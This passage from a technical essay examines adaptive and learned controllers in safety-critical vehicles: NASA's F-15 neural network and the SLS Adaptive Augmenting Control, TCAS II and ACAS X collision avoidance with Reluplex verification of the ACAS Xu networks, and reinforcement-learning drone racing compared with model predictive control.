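| −1.75 | 7% | – | 12° | – |

With a severe failure, the network more than doubled both margins. The figures with adaptation are approximate because the weights changed during the measurement and Bosworth used their average values, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. When he wrote his report, nobody had flown the −1.75 case with adaptation.

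Before each measurement the pilot flew a standard series of manoeuvres, including full rolls and turns at 3g and 4g, which also gave the network errors to learn from. The pilot then moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. After the milder failures the network's weights tended to settle as the errors shrank, as they ideally should, but after the severe ones some weights kept changing. When the pilot repeated the stick movements at a multiplier of −1.5 without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit and the overall gain rose further. The aircraft matched the reference model better but had less margin against fast oscillations, and a further rise in gain could eventually have made the structure vibrate.

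The network could not detect this loss because it responded to errors and did not measure stability margin. The failure had in effect made the gain too low, so raising the gain at first reduced the error and increased the margin, but beyond a certain point it only reduced the error. In the fastest part of the test, the aircraft could not physically keep up with the stick, so the network was also reacting to errors that no weight could remove. Bosworth notes that such fast movements would not occur in normal flight, but a gust or an evasive manoeuvre might have a similar effect.

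*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes how NASA went on to improve the network. According to Rhoades, the new networks first flew in September 2008 "after some delays". The aircraft made its last flight less than five months later, on 30 January 2009. Neither Rhoades nor NASA's *January 30, 2009* (2009) gives a reason for ending the experiments or links the retirement to the network's performance. The aircraft was almost 36 years old and one of a kind, which may be enough to explain its retirement. Later NASA tests on a modified F/A-18 compared adaptive controllers of differing complexity, partly because a simpler one might need much less testing.

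### One number between a half and two

A large rocket steers by swivelling its engines. IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control of NASA's Space Launch System* describes the SLS as highly flexible, with propellant that sloshes in its tanks and trajectories so optimized for payload that they leave the controller very little margin. If the controller's gain is too low, aerodynamic forces can turn the rocket off course and break it up, and if it is too high, the engines can make the structure vibrate. In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten give the example of a typical launch vehicle that, 30 seconds after lift-off, would remain stable until its gain doubled or fell to about 28 percent of its normal value.

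The SLS has an ordinary controller with gains that engineers choose in advance for each stage of the flight. Adaptive Augmenting Control (AAC) multiplies this controller's command by a single number k, with a separate k for pitch, yaw and roll. When k is 1, AAC has no effect. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, show that the version that flew on the SLS behaves approximately like this, leaving its limits aside:

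(1/c) dk/dt = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

The constant c sets how fast k changes, and Kₑ and Kₛ set how strongly it responds to the signals yₑ and yₛ. The signal yₑ grows when the rocket departs from the response of a reference model, and it raises k. The signal yₛ measures fast oscillation in the controller's own commands and lowers k. The software computes yₛ with digital counterparts of the filter and rectifier in the X-15's gain changer. The last term always pulls k back towards 1. If the tracking error contributes a steady 0.4 and there is no oscillation, k rises to 1.4 and returns to 1 once the error has gone. If an oscillation subtracts 0.7 while the error persists, k settles at 1 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.7.

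The X-15's autopilot continually searched for the edge of oscillation, whereas AAC keeps its gain near 1 unless something goes wrong. Unlike the F-15's network, AAC also does not retain its adjustments, so a violent gust 60 seconds into the flight does not change the controller for the rest of the ascent.

The software keeps k between 0.5 and 2. If the ordinary controller requests a pitch acceleration of 0.4 degrees per second squared, AAC can reduce this to 0.2 or increase it to 0.8. AAC cannot reverse a command, or add one when the ordinary controller requests nothing. By contrast, a system that adds a correction of up to two degrees of rudder can add the same amount whether the original command is large or zero, and can turn a small command into its opposite. Wall, Orr and VanZwieten (2014), in *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a further limit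 on how fast the inputs can change k, to guard against large or spurious signals.

The values 0.5 and 2 come from an existing rule that a launch vehicle's ordinary controller must remain stable if its gain halves or doubles (6 decibels either way), in case the engineers' model of the rocket is wrong. Orr and VanZwieten proposed to "allocate" some of this safety margin to the adaptation. If a fault held k at 2, a rocket that matched its model should still be stable, though in their example it would be at the limit of stability. If the rocket's real gain were also 20 percent higher than expected, the total would be 2.4 times the intended gain, and the rocket would become unstable. So the limit protects the rocket from a fault in AAC only if the rest of the rocket behaves roughly as predicted.

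A limit also restricts how much AAC can help. If the engines' steering loses half its effect, a k of 2 restores the normal response. If it loses two thirds, a k of 2 restores only two thirds of the normal response, and a larger k would do better. The designer has to set the limit before knowing how severe a failure will be. A higher limit would help after a severe failure, but it also allows more harm if the adaptation goes wrong.

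AAC had three design aims. In normal flight it should hardly adapt. Outside the expected conditions it should help the rocket follow its commands more closely. If the structure or the propellant began to oscillate unstably, it should keep the oscillation small enough to do no damage. The third aim allows some oscillation to remain because k drifts back towards 1 as the motion dies down. The motion then grows again, and the two can settle into a small, steady limit cycle.

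In simulations, Orr and VanZwieten tested the second and third aims on a typical launch vehicle. They tripled the aerodynamic forces that turn the vehicle and added a severe change in wind. The ordinary controller lost control of the vehicle, while AAC raised the gain and kept it stable. They then lowered the frequency of the main bending vibration by 30 percent and doubled its effect on the sensor. The ordinary controller shook the vehicle to its structural limit, but AAC lowered k to nearly 0.5 and the vehicle survived.

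### An F/A-18 that flew like a rocket

In 2013 NASA loaded prototype SLS software into a modified F/A-18 fighter, as Hanson, Miller and colleagues describe in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control*. Another controller replaced the fighter's own pitch response with one like the rocket's, which is much slower. Each run began with the nose about 35 degrees above the horizon. For about 70 seconds the software lowered it by 0.75 degrees per second, close to the SLS's average rate during the first part of its ascent. The software could also simulate sloshing fuel, flexing structure, wind and failed engine actuators.

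NASA flew about a hundred of these runs. AAC improved the autopilot's tracking after two actuator failures. VanZwieten and colleagues report that it also suppressed a real vibration in the F/A-18's structure that the engineers had deliberately made unstable. When the simulated rocket had an unstable bending motion, its tip moved more than the permitted 5 feet in every attempt. AAC delayed this considerably but didn't prevent it, so it did not achieve the third aim in that test.

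The worst results came when pilots steered by hand. The SLS programme was considering letting astronauts fly the rocket manually, and two test pilots flew 25 runs with an improvised version of this mode. Fairly vigorous stick movements contained fast components that AAC's filter treated as unwanted oscillation, so AAC lowered the gain. This made the rocket sluggish, so the pilot moved the stick harder, which lowered the gain again. In one run with wind shear and two failed actuators, k swung between 0.5 and 2, and the pilot reported an oscillation that seemed to be growing. Hanson and colleagues describe the response as unpredictable. On the next attempt the pilot made gentler inputs, and k stopped swinging.

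AAC did help in some manual runs. Without it, one pilot's commands made the simulated fuel slosh until the rocket exceeded its load limit; with it, he completed the run. But every type of scenario showed some tendency towards harmful interaction between AAC and the pilot, and Hanson and colleagues advised against combining AAC with manual steering unless NASA redesigned one of them. They thought calmer piloting could reduce the problem, but noted that astronauts would probably take over only after a failure, when people tend to make stronger corrections. The simulated steering design and control stick differed from the real rocket's, so the severity of the problem might differ there too.

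These runs show that a controller's actions can be hard to foresee even when their bounds are provable. k always stayed within its permitted range of 0.5 to 2, but that range allowed the same stick movement to produce a command four times as strong at one moment as at another.

### Two years of stability analysis

From August 2014 to August 2016, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center and the SLS programme jointly reviewed AAC's stability. The review was done outside the programme's regular design cycle, but it was only partly independent. Tannen VanZwieten, one of AAC's original designers, belonged to the Center and was the first author of the published summary, *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall, 2017).

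The usual stability calculations assume that the controller does not change, so the reviewers could not rely on them alone. They first repeated these calculations with k fixed at various values between 0.5 and 2, and found some loss of margin on a rocket that was working normally. But a changing gain can destabilize a system even if each of its values would be safe when held constant, much as a child can make a swing go higher by shifting weight at the right moments. So the reviewers also used the circle criterion, a test that covers any pattern of gain changes within a given range. The test is deliberately conservative because it includes patterns that AAC would never produce.

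The reviewers used Lyapunov analysis to try to prove stability. This requires finding a quantity, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, that must keep falling until the error is small. The original AAC did not meet the conditions for such a proof. The reviewers recommended changes, such as using the same error signal to set the gain and calculate the command, and the programme incorporated specific recommendations into the design. The resulting proof covers the terms that raise k and return it to 1. It does not cover the effect of the limits or the oscillation term, for which the team knew of no comparable proof technique. They analysed the oscillation term with describing functions, which approximate a nonlinear component by its response to a sine wave.

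The team measured AAC's benefit most directly in detailed simulations, by changing the rocket's gain until it became unstable. AAC added 5 decibels of gain margin on average, so the rocket could tolerate an additional change in gain of nearly 80 percent. It also reduced phase margin, which has a design guideline of 30 degrees, by about 5 degrees.

Simulations with random variations were less informative about AAC. They varied about 450 properties of the rocket and its surroundings, but the ordinary controller worked so well that AAC was barely needed. Doubling most of the variations made little difference. The team therefore wrote 48 "stressing cases" with severe problems. In one, an unstable vibration would have worn the engine actuators past their destruction limit without AAC, but with it they exceeded only their specified limit, near the end of the burn. The reviewers acknowledged that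 there might be failures nobody had thought of.

### Artemis I and II

The SLS first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. AAC was active until the main engines shut down. VanZwieten and colleagues report that k generally stayed within 10 percent of 1, except in yaw from 110 to 130 seconds after launch, when the two solid boosters were burning out and pushing unevenly. The designers had expected this, and k remained well within the range their simulations had predicted. After the boosters separated, AAC was more active in roll than predicted. The engineers traced this to friction in the bearings of the main engines' steering. When they added the friction to their model, the simulated roll activity increased as well.

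This flight is evidence that AAC meets its first design aim, but it provides little evidence about the other two because no emergency required AAC to save the rocket.

Artemis II launched four astronauts on 1 April 2026. In its early assessment, NASA (2026) reports that the rocket met its objectives and placed the spacecraft precisely where intended, but it gives no values for k. Those values would be interesting because NASA had planned to drop the boosters four seconds earlier than on Artemis I, which would shorten the burn-out period in which AAC had been most active.

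### Why AAC was acceptable on a crewed rocket

AAC's designers describe its authority limit as a fail-safe in case the adaptation went wrong. The F-15's engineers had also limited the size of their network's weights, and separate monitors in the flight computer kept the aircraft within safe conditions. Bosworth describes the result as a limited-authority system.

AAC's limit is easier to relate to stability than the F-15's limits were. It applies to one number that multiplies the whole command, so an engineer can compare it directly with a margin the rocket already has. The F-15's pitch network had seven weights, and their effect on stability depended on how they combined. When one weight reached its limit in the repeated test, the engineers could not tell from that how much margin the aircraft had left. AAC's authority limit therefore depends on the algorithm's simplicity and would have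 been much less useful on a complicated one. VanZwieten and colleagues similarly write that a "black box" with many adaptive gains would have been hard to justify even if it had performed better.

The idea for AAC began with Ares I, an earlier NASA rocket that engineers feared might be difficult to control, but their analysis found that conventional methods would give it adequate margins. The ordinary SLS controller also handled all the expected variations by itself, so the need for extra margin is a weaker explanation for AAC than it first appears. AAC offered protection against errors that engineers had missed. VanZwieten and colleagues list three rockets lost in the 1990s after modelling errors, and think that something like AAC might have saved them. They also cite a review in which advanced guidance and control methods in general, not AAC specifically, might have mitigated 41 percent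 of certain launch failures. A few extra decibels of margin are still appealing on an expensive rocket that flies rarely and, unlike a test aircraft, cannot build up experience in small steps.

The order of events also suggests that the programme adopted AAC because of the design itself and not the later evidence. It adopted AAC in November 2012, a year before the F/A-18 flights and almost two years before the stability review began. The decision must have rested on simulations and the form of the algorithm. The later work improved AAC and gave NASA grounds to keep it. The F-15 project had no comparable customer, since it was testing an idea on a research aircraft and not designing a controller for a vehicle that NASA had to fly.

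AAC's limit was probably necessary but not sufficient. Most of the evidence comes from AAC's designers, who had reason to present their choices as decisive, and they do not describe a rival version that NASA rejected for lacking a limit. The manual-steering tests are stronger evidence, because the limit worked as intended and the test team still recommended against using AAC.

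## Aircraft collision avoidance by written rules, computed tables and neural networks

The adaptive component on the Space Launch System could only scale commands that conventional software had already computed. In aircraft collision avoidance, engineers replaced the decision logic itself, moving from written rules to a table that a computer had optimized and then, in research, to neural networks. About once a second, all three designs take in the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft and either issue no advisory or issue one from a short list, such as "climb". An authority limit would achieve little here, because every advisory is an ordinary manoeuvre and the danger is in giving the wrong one or giving the right one too late.

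### The written rules of TCAS II

Airliner collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the US Congress to require an onboard system that works independently of air traffic control. This system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and its second version, TCAS II, is now compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies.

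According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the rules rely mainly on time and not on distance:

τ = distance / closing speed

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a τ of 30 seconds. The system calculates a second τ from the difference in altitude and the vertical closing speed. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it alerts the pilots to the other aircraft when both values fall below 40 seconds, and tells them how to manoeuvre when both fall below 25. Because τ stays large when two aircraft converge slowly, the rules also set fixed distances. In this altitude band, an intruder within 0.55 nautical miles and 600 feet vertically can trigger an instruction at almost any closing speed.

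TCAS II then chooses between a climb and a descent. It extends the intruder's present path in a straight line and simulates both options for its own aircraft, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute. It normally chooses the direction that gives more separation, but it avoids crossing the intruder's altitude if the other direction gives enough separation, which in this band means 350 feet. It then generally picks the gentlest advisory that achieves that separation.

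Suppose the aircraft is descending towards an intruder below it. A climb would leave 500 feet between them, and a faster descent past the intruder would leave 700. The rules choose the upward direction because 500 feet is enough. If levelling off would leave 400 feet, the pilots hear "level off". When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the units exchange messages so that they do not send both crews in the same direction.

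An engineer can follow these steps on paper, which makes causes easier to trace. On 1 July 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen in Germany. One crew was following TCAS, while the other was descending on a controller's instructions, even though TCAS had told it to climb. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, write that reversing the first crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow a reversal in that situation. Engineers knew what to add, but adding it took years. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), an MIT research centre that tests the logic, dates the proposed change to 2004, and the FAA dates the approval of the revised standard to June 2008. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, call the logic difficult to modify.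 The basic steps are simple, but the full specification adds special conditions for sensor noise, slow pilots and several intruders at once.

Readable rules can also work badly. In more than four years of US monitoring, 51 percent of TCAS instructions to manoeuvre concerned aircraft flying under visual rules with an intended vertical separation of 500 feet, which is normal and legal. Many of these alerts seem to result from the 600-foot threshold.

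### How ACAS X computes its advisories

Lincoln Laboratory designed the replacement, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in a different way. Its engineers do not write rules for when to climb. They write a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave over the next second, together with a list of costs. A near collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing or strengthening an advisory costs something extra. A computer then works out the cheapest advisory for every situation using dynamic programming:

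J(s) = the smallest value, over all advisories a, of c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)

Here s is a situation, such as a given altitude difference 20 seconds before the aircraft meet, and c(s, a) is the immediate cost of issuing advisory a in that situation. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ follows a second later. J(s) is the expected total cost from s onwards if the system always chooses the advisory that minimizes this total. The equation defines each J in terms of later ones, so the computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards.

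This example uses invented numbers to show how an alert is produced. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 10. Two aircraft at the same altitude are one second from meeting and, without an alert, have a 60 percent chance of colliding, so the expected penalty for staying silent is 600. A "climb" advisory reduces the chance to 20 percent, for an expected penalty of 10 + 200 = 210, so the table records "climb". If the aircraft are further apart in altitude and have only a 0.5 percent chance of colliding, the expected penalty for staying silent is 5, which is less than the penalty for an alert, so the table records no alert. The computer then moves back one second and uses 210 and 5 as the penalties for reaching those two situations.

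For the version that gives vertical advisories, the table took about ten minutes to compute on a desktop computer and is about 300 megabytes in size. In flight, the system uses its imperfect sensors to estimate where the aircraft might be, then looks up the corresponding entries. *ACAS X*, a web page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes this as machine learning, but the table comes from optimizing a model that engineers supplied, not from trial and error.

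In simulations of the 2012 ACAS X prototype, Kochenderfer and colleagues found 47 percent less collision risk than with TCAS and 40 percent fewer alerts. About 9 percent of the near collisions that would occur without any system still occurred with TCAS, compared with just under 5 percent with ACAS X. Alerts fell by 56 percent for aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart vertically and by 78 percent for those 1,000 feet apart. But on approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS. These are the developers' own figures for an unfinished system, though they also published the unfavorable result.

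### Finding the cause of an odd advisory

Nobody can read a table of millions of scores as a set of rules, but engineers can plot slices of it. In a slice that Kochenderfer and colleagues show from a simplified version, the system waits longer before alerting when two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude than when they are slightly further apart vertically. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The system waits because the aircraft may drift up or down in the next few seconds, so an early advisory could easily point the wrong way and need reversing.

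The other oddity is that the system gives no alert in the last five seconds before a collision. The simplified model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond, so it penalizes a later alert that could no longer help. This silence came from an unrealistic assumption, while the waiting was a sensible strategy that the TCAS rules lacked, but a reader could not tell this from the table alone. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that logic optimized for one fixed pilot response can become less safe when pilots respond differently. The full ACAS X model therefore includes a wide range of delays.

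So engineers could still trace causes, but they had to look in the model and the penalties instead of in a line of code. The system gave extra alerts on parallel approaches, for example, because the developers had not explicitly modelled these approaches. Changing the entries responsible by hand would have been a poor fix, because the computer used each entry to calculate others. The developers instead adjusted the inputs to the optimization, recomputed the table and tested it again. They had gone through six such rounds of testing by 2012.

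The tests drew on four kinds of encounter:

- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS
- artificial encounters from a statistical model of US airspace
- specific procedures, such as parallel approaches, some with deliberate pilot or controller errors
- rare and difficult encounters from the stress tests for TCAS.

Specialists also examined individual cases. In one, TCAS issued an advisory to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then reversed it to a climb two seconds later. ACAS X issued a single advisory, "do not descend", which probably matched what the crew already intended.

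The developers planned more stress tests, studies with pilots and a flight test in 2013 before regulators could accept the system. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) adds a complementary check by applying formal probabilistic verification to tasks defined with the ACAS X team. MGHPCC puts the simulated flight time at billions of hours. As with policies trained in simulation, these hours would not reveal a mistaken assumption shared by the optimization and the simulator, but the radar recordings give some protection because they come from real traffic.

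### Compressing the table for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can also give horizontal advisories. It can advise "clear of conflict", which requires no action, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second. The best choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction of the intruder, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table filled hundreds of gigabytes. After thinning, it had 120 million situations with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. Existing certified avionics could hold perhaps 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

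Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The best two advisories often have similar scores and a small error can swap them, so they increased the penalty for errors in the direction that could cause a swap. The trained network took up 2.4 megabytes and disagreed with the table's advisory in 2 percent of situations. It was 50 times slower than looking up the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and vertical timing. Each has about 11,000 parameters, and only one runs at a time.

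The first set of 45 networks performed worse than the table in 10 million simulated encounters, and Julian and colleagues found two causes. First, the table contained an abrupt penalty for ending an alert too early, and the networks, which produce smooth functions, blurred it. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used ordinary code to add it back afterwards. Second, engineers had tuned the table with small penalties added during operation, but these hardly affected the networks, because the training method had exaggerated the gap between the best advisory and the rest. The researchers retrained the networks to account for those penalties.

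| | Near collisions per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn | Encounters with an interrupted alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First 45 networks | 185 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Final 45 networks | 145 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The final networks roughly matched the table, a good result for software about a thousandth of its size. The gap between 147 and 145 is too small to show that the networks were safer, and they still reversed their turns slightly more often than the table did.

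### How Reluplex proves a property

Engineers can list every entry in a table, but a network accepts any combination of inputs, including those between the tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to check all these inputs at once and applied it to an early prototype of the 45 networks.

Each network has 300 units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative:

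output = max(0, sum)

A unit is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. If an engineer knew which units were active, the whole network would reduce to ordinary linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, solves efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex tries to examine as few of them as possible:

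1. The engineer states the opposite of the desired property. To prove that a network always orders a turn in some region, the engineer asks for an input in that region for which it does not.
2. The program treats each unit's sum and its output as two separate variables, and for now ignores the max rule that connects them.
3. The simplex method looks for values that satisfy all the linear equations and limits.
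4. If those values break the max rule at some unit, the program changes one of the unit's two variables to repair it, and returns to step 3.
5. If the same unit has needed five repairs, the program splits the problem in two. In one case the unit is active, so its output equals its sum, and in the other it is inactive, so its output is zero.
6. The program uses each new assumption to narrow the possible range of the other variables, which often settles further units without a split.

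Any values the program finds that satisfy all the constraints are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

Two units are enough to show this by hand. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input x, two units a and b, and an output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that y stays below 1.5. The program looks for an input with y ≥ 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so their ranges alone would allow y to be as high as 2 and don't rule out such an input. The simplex method might propose x = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5, which satisfies y = a + b but breaks the rule for b, since b should be 0 when x is positive. Changing x to −0.5 repairs b but breaks the rule for a. Further repairs also fix one rule by breaking another, so the program eventually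 splits on one of the units, here a.

*If a is active*, x is at least 0 and a = x, so a is at most 1. Since −x is not positive, b is zero. So y is at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.

*If a is inactive*, x is at most 0 and a = 0. Then −x lies between 0 and 1, so b = −x, which is at most 1. Again y is at most 1, a contradiction.

Both cases fail, so *y* stays below 1.5 for every *x* in the range, including values nobody tested. The program needed two cases instead of four because each assumption about *a* also settled *b*. Katz and colleagues found that in the real networks, too, splitting about 10 percent of the units often settled all the others.

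### What held and what failed

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
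| 3 and 4. With an intruder close ahead, either approaching or flying away more slowly, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved |
| 5 and 9. With a nearby intruder in a given position, the advisory is a strong turn in a given direction | 1 each | Proved |
| 6 and 10. With a sufficiently distant intruder, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
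| 8. With large vertical separation and a previous weak left turn, the advisory is either the same turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the table that simulations had already suggested, and the developers intended to retrain that network. In the case of property 2, the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the developers decided afterwards that this was acceptable. They may well be right, but that means the property did not describe what they wanted, and the usefulness of a proof depends on the property chosen.

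The proofs could also be wrong because the program, for speed, used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors and corrected for them, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently, so the method will not work quickly on every network.

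### From a correct advisory to separated aircraft

Property 3 shows that a proof about the network may have little bearing on whether aircraft collide. It covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with each aircraft flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second cannot separate them in that time. The network's answer is reasonable, but safety depends on whether its earlier advisories would have let the aircraft get into that situation.

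Safety depends on how the aircraft moves in response to each advisory and how its new position determines the next one. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that verification must include these dynamics, and demonstrates methods on simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. One such analysis proved a simplified horizontal system safe, but only with each aircraft flying at a single fixed speed.

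Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every possible near collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time to find the positions and advisories that could have led to it. If a sequence reached back to a point where the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, outside the system's range, the system had failed to prevent the near collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles before passing them to the networks.

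Bak and Tran also made the problem easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. The search still usually found collisions within a minute, and aircraft using the original networks, without rounding, collided from the same starting points. In some cases a slow aircraft could not get out of the way of a fast intruder in time. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Another collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's bearing passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. They consider the jump a likely cause, which suggests that engineers can sometimes trace a network's failure to something they can fix.

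Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 near collisions on average. Even in 150 million encounters, no near collision occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882. A low average collision rate can also hide collisions that the system itself causes. The FAA accepts that TCAS II, too, will cause some near collisions while preventing many more.

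Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound, and the networks received rounded inputs. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another collision when using the original networks. Their results do not show whether the original table would have failed in the same encounters, so blaming the compression, as they do in the title, may be premature.

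In 2018, Julian and colleagues wrote that using neural networks in certified, safety-critical avionics was unprecedented. More recent papers, including *MUC-G4* (2025) and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), still use the ACAS Xu networks to test verification software, but this does not establish that any certified system contains a neural version. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could make certification easier, because the network would then behave like a large lookup table. Engineers could check it case by case, yet it would need only a few megabytes of storage.

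## Racing drones flown by neural networks

The collision-avoidance networks were trained to reproduce a table that engineers had already computed, and their output was limited to a short list of advisories. In drone racing, researchers use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a network that controls the aircraft directly, issuing thrust and steering commands at least a hundred times a second. A crash usually damages only the drone, so researchers can fly at the limit of the motors and count the failures. They have also compared learned controllers with model-based ones on the same track, and raced learned controllers against human champions.

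### Three substitutes for the fastest lap

A racing drone steers by changing the speeds of its four propellers. It has to pass through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared an RL policy with two controllers that use model predictive control (MPC). The track had seven gates, two of them stacked one above the other, so the drone had to fly through the upper gate and dive straight back through the lower one, a manoeuvre called a split-S.

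Computing the fastest lap with a full model of the drone takes hours, which is far too slow for use in flight. Each controller therefore optimized a substitute for lap time.

*Trajectory tracking* uses a fastest lap computed in advance. This works like a timetable, giving the drone's position, speed and orientation at every moment. During the flight, MPC minimizes the deviation from it. Leaving out the weights on the individual terms, the cost is

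Σ ( ‖xₖ − x_ref,ₖ‖ + ‖uₖ − u_ref,ₖ‖ )

where x is the drone's state, u is the command, and "ref" marks the values in the timetable.

*Contouring control* keeps the planned path but drops the timetable. It minimizes

Σ ( ‖eₖ‖ + ‖ωₖ‖ ) − ρθ

Here e is the drone's distance from the path, ω is its rate of rotation, and θ is the distance it covers along the path within MPC's prediction horizon. A larger ρ makes the drone faster but less accurate.

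*Gate progress*, the RL objective, has no path at all. At each step the policy earns

‖g − pₖ₋₁‖ − ‖g − pₖ‖ − 0.01‖ωₖ‖

where g is the centre of the next gate and p is the drone's position. At 20 metres per second, a drone heading straight for the gate gets 0.2 metres closer in a hundredth of a second and earns 0.2 points, minus a small penalty for rotating. A collision costs 10 points. The distances gained on the way to a gate add up to the same total however long the drone takes. The incentive to hurry comes from the lower weight of later rewards and from the extra gates a fast drone can reach in the same time.

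The policy was a small network with two layers of 256 units. Its inputs were the drone's velocity and orientation and the corner positions of the next two gates. Its outputs were the total thrust and three rotation rates, which a conventional low-level controller converted into motor commands.

### Lap times and success rates

All three controllers relied on the same simple "nominal" model of the drone, either for optimizing in flight or for training. Song and colleagues tested them in a simulator that used the nominal model with random changes to thrust and drag, in a more realistic simulator that calculated the airflow around the propeller blades, and on a real drone.

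| Setting | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.14 s, 100% success |
| Realistic simulator | 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.26 s, 100% success |
| Real drone | 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

Tracking was fastest where its model was nearly right, but even there it failed more than half the time. The fastest possible lap uses all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections. At 20 metres per second, a drone 0.05 seconds behind schedule is a metre out of position and cannot catch up. The controller may then cut a corner and hit a gate. On the real drone, tracking caused a crash immediately after launch.

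The comparison was not quite equal, because the RL policy had trained with simulated delays and with varied thrust and drag, while the MPC controllers worked from a single model. But Romero had developed the contouring controller in earlier work, so the team is unlikely to have used it carelessly.

Song and colleagues also do not say how many times they flew the real drone or what counted as a successful run, though in simulation they started each controller from 50 random positions. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) uses the same measure and describes it as the share of successful runs out of ten, each of three laps. Ten runs cannot give a success rate of 85 percent, and the smallest number that gives it exactly is 20, with 17 successes. Some of the success rates in *MPCC++*, such as 83.3 and 96.7 percent, also fit 30 separate laps better than ten runs. If the 85 percent refers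 to single laps, and laps fail independently, the policy would complete three in a row only 61 percent of the time. If it refers to three-lap runs, the success rate for a single lap would be about 95 percent under the same assumption. With only 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent.

Tracking can be reliable if the drone flies more slowly. In earlier work cited by Song and colleagues, Foehn and others planned the trajectory for less thrust than the drone could deliver. Their controller completed every run, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, 14 percent longer than RL's. Romero and others had similarly tuned contouring control for robustness and averaged 5.8 seconds.

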